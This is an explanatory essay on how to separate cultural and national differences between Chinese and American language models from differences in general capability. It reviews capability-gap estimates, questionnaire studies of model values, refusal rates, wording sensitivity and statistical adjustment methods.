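# Separating cultural and national differences in AI model behaviour from differences in general capability

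## Why a model's country of origin is hard to isolate

Companies and institutes in several countries build large language models, and most of the strongest come from the United States and China. The models differ in what they say about local history and etiquette, in the moral and political opinions they express, and in which requests they decline. Researchers and journalists often sort these differences by country of origin, meaning the country where a model's developer is based, and interpret them as cultural. But models from different countries also differ in general capability, and a weaker model makes more mistakes about every place, including its home country.

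In a hypothetical test, a Chinese model and an American one answer 200 questions about Chinese customs, such as why a clock makes a bad present or which sums of money to avoid in a red envelope. The Chinese model gets 80% right and the American model 70%. The ten-point gap may well exist because one of the models is Chinese, but "Chinese" here covers many things about the model.

The models may differ in size (the number of adjustable values inside them) or in training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train them). Larger models with more training tend to retain more obscure facts, including facts about China. Language coverage, the amount of text in each language that a model learned from, could also produce the ten-point difference, because Chinese text contains more about Chinese customs and practice in Chinese helps a model understand a question in Chinese. Post-training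 could matter too. In this stage, which follows the initial training on bulk text, a company shapes how the model answers and what it refuses. An American model whose post-training rewards caution might hedge on a question about what Chinese people do and lose the mark.

Regulation and product choices also tend to differ by country. Chinese rules require providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) note that a model's origin combines the effects of such rules with those of its training data, architecture and alignment choices. Product choices include whether a company publishes its model's weights (the learned values, which anyone can then download and run) or only sells access. The leading Chinese models mostly have open weights and the leading American ones mostly do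 not, so a comparison of countries is often also a comparison of open with closed models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

The remaining factor is culture in a narrower sense, meaning what engineers and the raters they pay think a good answer looks like, and the assumptions found throughout the training text the engineers chose.

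### How large the gap in capability and compute is

General capability is the easiest of the rival explanations to quantify. It is what a model's scores on many unrelated tests have in common. Epoch AI estimates it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which fits one figure to each model from its results on many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), giving more weight to more informative benchmarks. Epoch set the index's arbitrary scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an American model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. When the index came out, a five-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete.

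From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of this index came from the United States, and Epoch AI put the Chinese lag at seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a similar result in April 2026, when it placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own technical paper put the lag at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025.

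Other measures make the gap look much smaller. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the gap between the top American and Chinese models has closed "almost completely". The Next Web (2026) gives the ratings behind that claim, which come from Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers. In March 2026, the best American model was rated 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464. On this kind of scale, a 39-point lead means that users prefer the leader in about 56 of 100 match-ups. These ratings measure which replies people prefer, which may not reflect what the models can do.

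The measured gap between Chinese and American models depends heavily on the benchmark, as Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows. Its release in July 2026 upset the common estimate that Chinese models were six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it within three points of Claude Fable 5, then the leading American model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) calculated that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, where agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the weight, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary calculation of the Epoch index.

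Gaps stated as percentages are even harder to interpret, because they depend on the test. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state newspaper China Daily put it at around 3% in October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, against 95.5% for the American GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, the same models scored 41.7% and 78.0%. GLM-5.2 is therefore 4% behind on the first test and 47% behind on the second. The gaps may differ because strong models have little room to pull ahead on the science test, because GLM-5.2 is weaker at programming, or because companies can tune a model to public benchmarks but not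 to a private one. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do more of this tuning, in which case its own index would understate how far those models trail. The wording of the prompt can also matter about as much as the reported national gap. CAISI found that mathematics scores fell by 5–10% without a prompt that Z.ai supplies for mathematics.

In mid-2026, Chinese models seem to have lagged American ones by around half a year on broad measures and by very little on some narrow ones. The gap may have grown since. Claude Fable 5 scored about 160 on the Epoch index in July, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that its successor, Fable 5.2, had set a record of 174 by November. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) estimated that the lag could be up to nine months.

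The gap in compute is far wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* counts by owner instead of location and gives Chinese companies just over 5% at the end of 2025. Both figures for China are uncertain, because smuggled chips may be about a third of its total. Epoch AI also estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about 16 times the 4.2 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model from November 2025, though it marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative.

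Yet those two models were only five points apart on the capability index. Compute and capability are related, but neither can substitute for the other. In the same Epoch data, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight American model, and the Chinese Qwen3-235B each took just under 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and they scored 139.6 and 139.4 respectively. A version of Qwen3-235B released three months later, with the same compute estimate, scored 145.3. A study that matched models on compute would therefore treat the two Qwen versions as equals, even though their capability scores differ by about six points.

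### Three kinds of cultural behaviour

Whether a capability gap of this size spoils a cultural comparison depends on what the tester is measuring. People use "cultural" for at least three kinds of behaviour, and capability affects each in a different way.

Cultural knowledge means facts and norms particular to a place, on which a tester can mark answers right or wrong. The clock and the red envelope are examples. General capability directly affects the score, because a model that knows more in general will usually know more about Chinese customs too. Two companies' models could therefore score ten points apart without any cultural difference between the companies.

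Expressed values are the opinions a model gives on questions with no correct answer, such as whether children owe their parents obedience. Researchers usually compare them with surveys of people. Capability still affects these answers, because a model has to understand the question, keep to the answer format and give the same opinion when the options come in a different order. Suppose two models would both average 4.5 on a five-point scale if they always followed the question, but the weaker one loses track half the time and picks an option at random, which averages 3. Its mean is then 3.75, which could be mistaken for a more moderate opinion.

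Larger models sometimes answer fewer questions than smaller ones from the same company, which makes national differences in response rates harder to interpret. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave seven psychological questionnaires to nine models in Chinese and English. They counted non-answers, meaning refusals, evasions and outputs that they could not score. The three models from China-based companies gave no usable answer to 26.4% of items, compared with 6.8% for the other six. But the rate was also 16.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.9% for the smaller Flash-Lite, and 10.9% for GPT-5.4 and 4.7% for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. A plausible explanation is that the larger models more often treat questions about their own feelings as not applicable to software, but the counts alone cannot confirm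 this. Shao and colleagues call their origin results exploratory, and three Chinese models are probably too few to support a firmer conclusion.

The third kind is political stance and refusal, such as which side a model takes on a disputed territory or whether it will discuss a protest. Post-training and law probably matter more here than ability. The main danger is that a tester will mistake a refusal for ignorance, or a weak model's vague answer for evasion. CAISI switched off the outer layer of safety filters on the American models before measuring their capability, because refusals would otherwise have lowered their scores. Differences in refusal between countries also vary by topic. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, so a comparison based only on those questions would suggest that Chinese models are more permissive in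 general.

### Confounders and mediators

Statisticians separate two roles that a third factor can play in a comparison like this. A confounder influences both a model's origin group and its score, and so can produce a gap that origin did not cause. A mediator is a step through which origin affects behaviour. Adjusting for a confounder removes a distortion, while adjusting for a mediator removes part of the very effect under study. Drawn in words, the main routes from a country to a test score look something like this:

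- country → chips and money → training compute → general capability → score
- country → the text a company collects → language coverage → language proficiency and local facts → score
- country → law and company policy → post-training → stance and refusals → score
- country → the judgement of engineers and raters → post-training → opinions and style → score

Compute is mostly a confounder. Access to chips and money helps determine which companies can build a large model, and therefore which models represent each country in a study. It also raises scores on nearly every test. American export controls leave Chinese companies with fewer chips because they are Chinese, so for a question about the country as a whole, compute is a step on the way from origin to score. This matters much less for a question about culture, since a chip shortage does not affect scores through the country's customs,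 values or books.

Language coverage is a harder case. A Chinese company collects a great deal of Chinese text because it is in China, its customers write Chinese and its engineers can judge the quality. Learning from that text is arguably a large part of what makes a model Chinese. If a researcher adjusts for coverage, the ten-point gap on customs may shrink to almost nothing, and they may then report that origin makes no difference. The adjusted figure shows only whether a Chinese company's model would know more about Chinese customs than an American company's model that had learned from the same Chinese text. That is worth knowing, but it is narrower than the original question.

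The two roles are also hard to separate in practice. If the benchmarks behind a capability score are mainly in English, the score partly measures English coverage, so a researcher who adjusts for it unintentionally adjusts for some language coverage too.

### Three questions behind one gap

A claim such as "Chinese and American models differ" can refer to the total difference between the two countries' models from all causes, the difference between models of equal general capability, or the part of the difference due to culture.

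The invented test of customs shows how far apart the answers can be. The total difference is ten points in the Chinese model's favour. Now suppose that the American model is eight points ahead on the capability index, and that among models from the same country each index point goes with half a percentage point on the customs test. The American model then owes four of its correct answers in every hundred to its greater general ability. At equal capability the gap is

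10 + (0.5 × 8) = 14 points.

Adjusting for general capability widened the gap. On a matching test of American customs, where the American model leads by ten points, the same adjustment would shrink its lead to six. As long as Chinese models trail in general capability, raw scores will tend to understate what they know about China and overstate what American models know about the United States.

The part due to culture is harder to pin down, because people who agree on the numbers may define culture differently. Suppose that nine of the 14 points come from the extra Chinese text. Someone who regards a country's writing as the main carrier of its culture will count those nine as cultural. Someone who means only the judgement of the people who built the model will attribute at most five points to culture, and some of those may be due to law or product choices.

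A buyer wants to know the total difference between models, whatever its cause. A travel company that needs a chatbot for visitors to Chengdu does not care whether the better model scored higher because it was trained on more chips or on more Chinese novels. It needs only the scores of the two products on its shortlist, not national averages, and it needs them for the form of each product it would use. For example, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from the published weights on its own servers, and it warns that the developer's online service may give different results, especially on safeguards.

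A regulator deciding whether foreign models need special treatment will learn more from comparing equally capable models. If foreign models give poor answers about local law only because they are weaker, a rule about origin would miss weak domestic models that make the same mistakes, and it might be outdated by the next release. If the difference persists between equally capable models, origin is at least a useful warning sign, even when nobody knows which of the factors that come with origin is responsible.

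The social scientist usually wants to isolate the effect of culture, which is the hardest job of the three. It requires deciding which of the ways a country can affect a model's score count as cultural, then varying those while holding chips, law and product choices constant. Matching models on capability controls for only one of these routes. A model's origin can also be mixed, since some Chinese models owe part of their ability to distillation, meaning training on the outputs of other models, in this case American ones. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) classes this as a US-derived capability.

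## Questionnaire studies that compare models by country

Researchers who compare the expressed values of Chinese and American models usually use a questionnaire written for people. They give it to each model, score the answers and measure how close the scores are to those of people in each country. This method is inexpensive, and large human samples already exist. Most of these studies find that Chinese models answer more like Americans than like Chinese people, but one large study that used a different method found clear regional differences.

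### Chinese and American models on two moral surveys

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct comparison, which gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models. In the first, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0, respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each of 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity describes them. The second consisted of 19 items from the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion survey. These items ask how justifiable actions such as divorce, euthanasia and the death penalty are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The human answers came from 517 Chinese and 515 American participants for the moral questionnaire, and from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American participants for the survey items.

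The researchers ran the questionnaires in Chinese and in English. In each language, the system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the question) gave the model a Chinese persona, an American persona or none. Each model answered 20 times in each of these six conditions, and they averaged the answers.

To compare a model with a person, the researchers first z-scored each respondent's 36 or 19 ratings by subtracting the respondent's average and dividing by the spread of their ratings. This removes any general habit of giving high or low marks. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the two sets of scores, which after z-scoring equals the ordinary correlation. It is 1 when the two sets match exactly and 0 when they are uncorrelated. A model gets a high similarity if it rates the same actions relatively high and relatively low as the person does.

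All the models' answers were closer to those of American participants than to those of Chinese participants. On the World Values Survey items, the gap in similarity was .30 overall, and it was .03 larger for American models (about .315) than for Chinese models (about .285). On the moral questionnaire, the gap was about .175 and did not differ significantly between American and Chinese models (p > .7).

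Language and persona mattered more than the developer's country, though the differences were small. On the World Values Survey items, similarity was .042 higher when the model answered in the participant's language, .038 higher when it had a persona of the participant's nationality, and .008 higher when it came from the participant's country. On the moral questionnaire, the figures were .017, .014 and .004. Switching from English to Chinese makes a model more similar to Chinese participants and less similar to American ones, so it narrows the gap between the two similarities by about twice .042, or a little over a quarter.

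A few items account for much of the models' lean toward American answers. The models and the American participants gave their highest ratings to statements about care, while the Chinese participants gave these only average ratings. The models and the Americans also rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable, and corporal punishment as less justifiable, than the Chinese participants did. Haslett and colleagues suggest that English text, training on the outputs of American models, and post-training for harmlessness may all contribute. They call this speculation because the companies do not reveal their training data.

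The moral questionnaire may be a poor test of whether a model resembles Chinese people. Haslett and colleagues found that the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese participants, so a model that reproduced those averages perfectly would have looked slightly American. All 20 models leaned towards the Americans much more than the Chinese average did, so their lean is probably real. But the questionnaire could easily miss a modest effect of a model's country of origin. The World Values Survey items do not have this problem and are the better evidence.

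### Asking a model to answer as someone else

A researcher can also ask a model to answer as a typical person from some country, which tests the model's knowledge of people at least as much as its own opinions. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested five American and five Chinese models this way, covering 20 countries and 20 languages. It used a 24-question survey by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which scores a country on six dimensions such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy.

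The models gave middling answers for every country. As a result, the raw error was smallest for India, apparently because India's real scores are close to the world average. Sukiennik and colleagues therefore devised a deviation ratio:

deviation ratio = (the country's average distance from the global average) ÷ (the model's average distance from the country's real scores)

If a country is 20 points from the global average and a model misses the country's real scores by 10, the ratio is 2. A model that always gave the global average would get 1. The United States had a ratio of 1.99, so the models' error was about half what it would have been if they had given the global average. China had a ratio of 0.87, so the models' error was slightly larger than if they had given the global average.

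The Chinese models matched American scores better than the American models did, whether the prompt was in English or Chinese. Prompting in Chinese moved the American models closer to Chinese scores and the Chinese models further from them.

Sukiennik and colleagues describe the relation between model size and alignment as "somewhat log-linear", meaning that each doubling in size goes with a roughly similar gain in alignment. Yet the best model overall was GLM-4, from the company now called Z.ai, which was the second smallest of the ten, with nine billion parameters. The trend is weak evidence because the sizes of four of the American models are estimates and three of the five Chinese models are versions of Qwen 2.5. Still, the largest American models were probably several times larger than any Chinese one, so size is unlikely to explain why the Chinese group did better on the United States.

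Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, also used Hofstede's survey, with two DeepSeek models and four GPT models. They changed the questions to ask about "the average person", so that the models would answer, and collected 20 complete surveys for each combination of model, language and country prompt. Their measure is the sum of the differences from a country's real scores on the six dimensions, and they call a total of 90 or less a strong alignment. Some of the results without a country prompt were:

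| Model | Prompt language | Distance to US | Distance to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | English | 68.5 | 298.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chinese | 119.5 | 233.5 |
| GPT-5 | English | 76.75 | 222.75 |
| GPT-4 | English | 191.75 | 127.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | English | 155 | 240 |
| GPT-4.1 | Chinese | 182.75 | 89.25 |

The closest match to China in the study came from GPT-4.1, an American model. The closest match to the United States, at 63.25, came from DeepSeek-V3 when Luther and Brown asked it in Chinese to answer as an average person from China.

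These distances should not be taken too literally, because a model's distance from a country depends partly on which other models are in the study. Hofstede's formulas include a constant for each dimension, which shifts the scores onto a scale from 0 to 100, and Luther and Brown set the constants from the range of the models' own answers.

*The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025), the same researchers' second study, makes it possible to check how much this matters. It used eight models, six countries and English prompts only, with 50 surveys per condition. DeepSeek-V3.1's distance from the United States fell from 76.25 in the first study to 52.13 in the second. About half of that change came from a new constant for one dimension, long-term orientation. DeepSeek-V3's distance rose from 68.5 to 97.91.

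The broad pattern was the same, with five of the eight models closest to the United States and both DeepSeek models more than 40 points per dimension away from China. But Llama 3.1, from the American company Meta, was closest to Iran. All six of Llama's scores were between 32 and 67, so this result probably doesn't reflect Iranian values. A model that gives middling answers may end up near a country with middling scores.

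### Why descriptions of politicians give a different result

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, in prompts that did not mention opinions. Each model then read its own descriptions in a new conversation and rated on a five-point scale how favourable the writer seemed to be. Buyl and colleagues chose this method over a questionnaire because models answer direct questions about their opinions inconsistently and users rarely ask such questions. The models came from China, the United States, Russia, Europe and the Middle East, and each was tested in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported. The researchers labelled the figures with 61 political tags, such as support for equality or criticism of China, and compared the average ratings for each tag.

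Western models were relatively favourable to figures associated with human rights, minorities and equality, and Chinese models were particularly critical of figures who oppose China. In a direct comparison of American models prompted in English with Chinese models prompted in Chinese, the American models gave better ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and the Chinese models gave better ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

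That comparison changes both the prompt language and the model's origin, and language had an effect on its own, since prompts in Chinese produced more favourable accounts of pro-China figures when averaged over all models. However, models from different regions also differed when Buyl and colleagues averaged over languages, so prompt language probably does not explain the whole difference.

Models from the same country also differed a good deal. Google's Gemini was more favourable to progressive figures than xAI's Grok. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen favoured figures associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's model favoured those associated with central planning. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes of any of these differences.

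The results of Buyl and colleagues conflict less with those of Haslett and colleagues than they seem to. Buyl and colleagues subtracted the overall average for each tag, which removes any lean that all the models share. Haslett and colleagues compared models with people, so the shared lean remains in their results.

Suppose that Americans give an action an average rating of 8, Chinese people 3, American models 7.6 and Chinese models 7.0. We could correctly conclude that both groups of models resemble Americans if we compared them with people, and that the Chinese models lean in the Chinese direction if we compared the models with each other.

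The subject matter probably also contributes. Chinese law and company policy directly affect how a model describes a Hong Kong dissident, but have much less effect on how it rates divorce. The role-playing studies are harder to interpret, because a model with no particular values may still imitate Chinese people badly if it has too little information about them or relies on stereotypes.

Technical choices can reverse a result even when the people and the questions stay the same. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four small models. He calculated the mean squared difference between a model's answers and a population's average answers. By the same measure, the United States and Britain are .009 apart, and Germany and Iran are .069 apart.

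When a small model from the French company Mistral reasoned before answering, it differed from the American population by .022 if Libovický sampled its replies at random, and by .188 if it always produced its most probable next word. The first difference is about the same as that between Americans and people in another Western country, while the second is larger than that between Americans and Iranians.

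A model's answers can also match a population's well on average but correlate with each other in ways not seen in any human population. Among people, some views tend to go together, such as wanting a larger role for religion and wanting mothers of young children to stay at home. Libovický measured how much these correlations differed between groups. Pairs of countries differed by .64 to .95, but the Mistral model differed from Americans by 1.62 in the setting where its average answers fitted best. Haslett and colleagues sampled each answer 20 times, which avoids the problem with most-probable answers. But they used one averaged profile per model, so their analysis cannot show whether a model's answers correlate as people's do.

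### What missing answers do to the comparison

All these methods can use only the answers a model gives. Shao and colleagues found that the three models from China-based companies failed to answer 26.37% of items on average, compared with 6.80% for the other six, but the rates varied widely within both groups. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed to answer 37.81% of items, Doubao-Seed-1.8 21.03% and Kimi-K2 20.26%, while the other six models ranged from 1.94% to 16.84%. The groups do not overlap, which is some evidence of a real difference, but the gap between DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2 is almost as large as the gap between the group averages.

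The test language also made a large difference. Every model gave more non-answers in English than in Chinese. Kimi-K2 left 34.06% of the English items unanswered but 6.45% of the Chinese ones, which is close to the average for the non-Chinese models. An English-only study would have made Kimi-K2 look far more evasive than it is in Chinese.

It is also unclear what a non-answer means. Shao and colleagues recorded a non-answer only after five failed attempts at an item, but the count still mixes refusals with empty or badly formatted replies. They also limited each reply to 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a model that tends to explain first might have been cut off before answering.

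Models failed to answer 26.67% of items on loyalty and 21.67% of those on purity, but less than 3.4% of those on dominance and moral disengagement. Haslett and colleagues' Chinese participants gave high ratings on loyalty, so the data may be most incomplete where a difference between the countries is most plausible.

Shao and colleagues do not treat country of origin as a cause, partly because the groups also differ in company, model family and deployment. Some pairs of models from different groups had more similar profiles than pairs from the same group.

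This can introduce selection bias, because the items or models that remain may not represent the missing ones. Suppose a model would rate five uncontroversial actions at 8 and five controversial ones at 2, for an average of 5. If it refuses to rate the controversial five, its average rises to 8, so its caution makes it look more permissive.

Haslett and colleagues avoided this distortion by dropping whole models. Claude Opus 4, GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and ERNIE 4.5 each refused at least one World Values Survey item in all 20 attempts, so the main analysis of that survey leaves them out. But the results then depend on which models remain. Buyl and colleagues found an earlier model in Baidu's ERNIE series to be relatively supportive of Chinese values and policies, so leaving out ERNIE 4.5 could have made the effect of origin look smaller.

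More models, including ERNIE, answered when they were given a Chinese or American persona, and Haslett and colleagues had to drop only three. The effect of origin was still tiny in that analysis, so the exclusions probably do not explain why Chinese models look American. This check is only partial, because a model with an assigned nationality may not give the answers it would give by default.

### How much the answers depend on the wording

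A more basic objection is that the models may not have stable values to compare. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 survey questions to five American and European models and compared the answers with human data from 15 countries. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the option's number instead of its text. These changes do not affect a question's meaning, but they often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between the human populations of those countries, which was .114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

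Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The original test forced a choice between two options. When Khan and colleagues offered a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose the midpoint for every pair of 11 countries. When they removed the midpoint, it again favoured some countries over others.

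Khan and colleagues conclude that the test format largely creates such preferences, though they accept that stable preferences might exist in specific circumstances. Their conclusion seems too strong for this example, because a model may have learned in post-training to pick the safe option whenever there is one, and it could still have a weak preference.

When Shao and colleagues repeated their questionnaires with the same prompt, each model's answers varied much less than answers varied between models. A classifier could tell from the scores and non-answers which of the nine models had produced them about 84% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. A second version of the instructions changed some models' answers noticeably and others' very little. The effect of wording therefore seems to be a larger problem than variation between repeated runs.

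Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured both kinds of variation in 12 models. They used ten survey questions that place a country on a map with two axes, one from survival to self-expression and the other from traditional to secular values. Each model answered under 30 system prompts, which combined three tones with ten ways of describing an ordinary person. For each model and question they calculated

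noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) ÷ variation between models

When this value is above 1, a single test cannot reliably distinguish a model from the group average. This happened in 49 of 117 cases (42%), and for GPT-4o it happened on six of the ten questions. Adding the two kinds of variation gives a cautious upper limit on the noise, so the true proportion may be lower. Changing the tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 map units, which is comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. Nguyen and Ahmad could not place two of the 12 models because those models refused certain questions. One of them, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, did not rate homosexuality or abortion under any prompt.

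Still, all ten models that could be placed on the map were in its self-expression half under the neutral wording, and the other tones moved them further in that direction on average. The lean shared by models from different countries therefore seems large enough to detect despite the noise.

The difference between Chinese and American models is much less certain to survive a change in wording. Haslett and colleagues found a difference only a tenth as large as the shared lean, and they used one wording of each questionnaire in each language. Asking 20 times averages out random variation between runs, but not any effect of the wording. Using two languages adds further uncertainty because a translated item may not measure quite the same thing as the original.

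### Groups that differ in more than country

None of the studies that compared countries matched the models on general capability, and Nguyen and Ahmad's map suggests that this could matter a lot. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B come from the same Chinese company and model family, but they are about 4.8 units apart on the map, while Qwen2.5-7B is only about 0.8 units from GPT-4o. In this case, changing the size within one family made a far larger difference than changing the country. Some of the gap may be noise, although the 3B model hardly moved when the tone changed.

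Haslett and colleagues chose their models for performance and availability, and did not match them on size or release date. The Chinese group includes two models from 2023, Baichuan2-13B and Yi-34B, and the small DeepSeek-V2-Lite, as well as much stronger models such as Kimi K2. The American group's only 2023 model, GPT-4, was among the strongest of its time.

This mismatch could produce the small effect of origin that they found. A weak model that misunderstands some items will give answers that correlate less with everyone's. Its similarities to Americans and to Chinese people shrink in proportion, and so does the gap between them. If misunderstandings made the Chinese models' similarities about 10% smaller, the gap would fall from .315 to .285, which would account for the entire interaction on the World Values Survey items. The Chinese models would then seem less American even though their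 answers were no closer to those of Chinese people. One way to check is to see whether they are closer to Chinese participants than the American models are, or only further from Americans.

The study's tiny standard errors are based on thousands of pairings of a person with a model, but there are only 20 models, so the small errors do not settle the matter.

A null result, such as the one on the moral questionnaire, can occur when real influences cancel out. Suppose that Chinese training text raises a Chinese model's similarity to Chinese people by .05, and that training on the outputs of American models lowers it by .05. The average difference between the two countries' models would then be zero. Greater capability could also hide an effect of origin if the two shifted answers in opposite directions.

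## Adjusting for size and general capability

When models from two countries differ in general capability, a researcher can try to remove the effect of that difference by calculation. One method comes from a debate about safety benchmarks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) examines whether the benchmarks that developers present as measures of AI safety measure anything other than general capability. If they don't, a company can train a larger model and advertise its higher score as progress on safety. A cultural benchmark might also measure only general capability.

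### How to calculate a capability score

Ren and colleagues started with a table with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine, general knowledge and common sense. They rescaled every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that tests with widely spread scores would not count more than the others.

They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from one model to the next. The weights in that sum make up the first principal component. Strong models tend to do well on nearly every test and weak models badly, so this sum mostly separates strong models from weak ones. It gives each model one number:

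capability score = w₁ × (rescaled score on test 1) + … + w₁₂ × (rescaled score on test 12)

For 26 chat models, this number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the table. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, Llama-3 8B scored 1.10 and Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56. These figures are relative to the other models in the table, so adding or dropping models would change them.

Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability score and again by their score on a safety benchmark, then used Spearman's rank correlation to calculate how well the two rankings agreed. They call the result the capabilities correlation. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of .675 with each other, and the researchers counted anything below .40 as low. MT-Bench uses a set of 80 conversations to test how well a model's replies suit human preferences. Its capabilities correlation was .787, so it was measuring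 much the same thing as an ordinary capability test.

The method can be applied to culture by replacing the safety benchmark with, for example, 200 questions about Chinese customs. A correlation of .8 with general capability would suggest that the questions rank models much as a general exam would, while a correlation of .2 would suggest that they measure something else, which could be little more than noise. Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation does not guarantee a good benchmark.

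However, the correlation does not answer the question about countries. It uses only the models' ranks, so it cannot show how many points on the customs test correspond to a given difference in capability. It can also be very high even when countries really differ.

### Comparing what capability leaves unexplained

To compare countries, a researcher can predict each model's cultural score from its capability and then see which country's models do better than predicted. The difference between a model's actual and predicted scores is its residual. All the numbers in the following example are invented. Four models take a test of Chinese customs, and the best-fitting straight line through their results is

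predicted score = 64 + 0.8 × (capability − 140).

| Model | Capability | Actual score | Predicted score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese model 1 | 130 | 56 | 56 | 0 |
| Chinese model 2 | 140 | 66 | 64 | +2 |
| American model 1 | 140 | 62 | 64 | −2 |
| American model 2 | 150 | 72 | 72 | 0 |

The American models average 67 on this test about China, six points above the Chinese models' 61. But the average residual is −1 for the American models and +1 for the Chinese models, so after adjustment the Chinese models lead by two points. The American models had the higher raw scores because their greater general capability more than made up for their weaker local knowledge. The capabilities correlation in this example is .95, so a researcher who looked only at that figure might have concluded that the test had nothing to do with country.

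Even the two-point lead underestimates the difference between countries. The two models with a capability of 140 differ by four points, and at every other level the Chinese model is also four points above the American trend. Comparing residuals misses half of this difference because the line was fitted without accounting for country. Within each country, the score rises by one point for each point of capability. But the weaker models in the sample are mostly Chinese and score higher than expected for their capability. This makes the line through all four models too shallow, so part of the effect of origin is counted as an effect of capability.

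The remedy is to estimate both effects at once:

score = −78 + 1 × capability + 4 (if the model is Chinese)

This fits all four models exactly. The same result follows from the averages:

adjusted gap = raw gap − slope × capability gap = −6 − 1 × (−10) = +4

Here the slope is the number of points on the cultural test that go with one point of capability. The conclusion depends heavily on this number. At a slope of 0.6 the adjusted gap would be zero, but at 0.5 the American models would still be ahead by one point. With only a handful of models, a researcher may be unable to tell 0.5 from 1. Errors in the capability scores also usually flatten the estimated slope, so the adjustment corrects too little for capability.

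### Two model families with different slopes

The example also assumes that one slope fits every model. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, found that this assumption can be badly wrong. They tested whether a model that is better at a language also gives a better picture of its speakers' values. They compared three of Google's Gemma 2 models (with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) with three successive OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o). Both companies are American, so the study does not compare countries of origin.

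Rystrøm and colleagues prompted each model in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They asked it to imagine a researcher interviewing ten representative citizens about a topic, such as divorce or army rule, and to summarise what each person said. The prompts named no country, so the language was the only clue to the country. GPT-3.5 Turbo then labelled each summary as for, against or neither, which gave the share of imaginary citizens in favour of each of 35 topics. The researchers measured cultural alignment as the rank correlation between these shares and the shares of real people in favour in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

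They varied the wording of both the topics and the instructions, and used 300 prompts for each model in each language. They also measured self-consistency, the correlation between a model's shares when it answered about the same topics more than once. Their regression was, in slightly simplified notation,

CAᵢ = αⱼ + β₁ × consistencyᵢ + β_fl × capabilityᵢ + εᵢ

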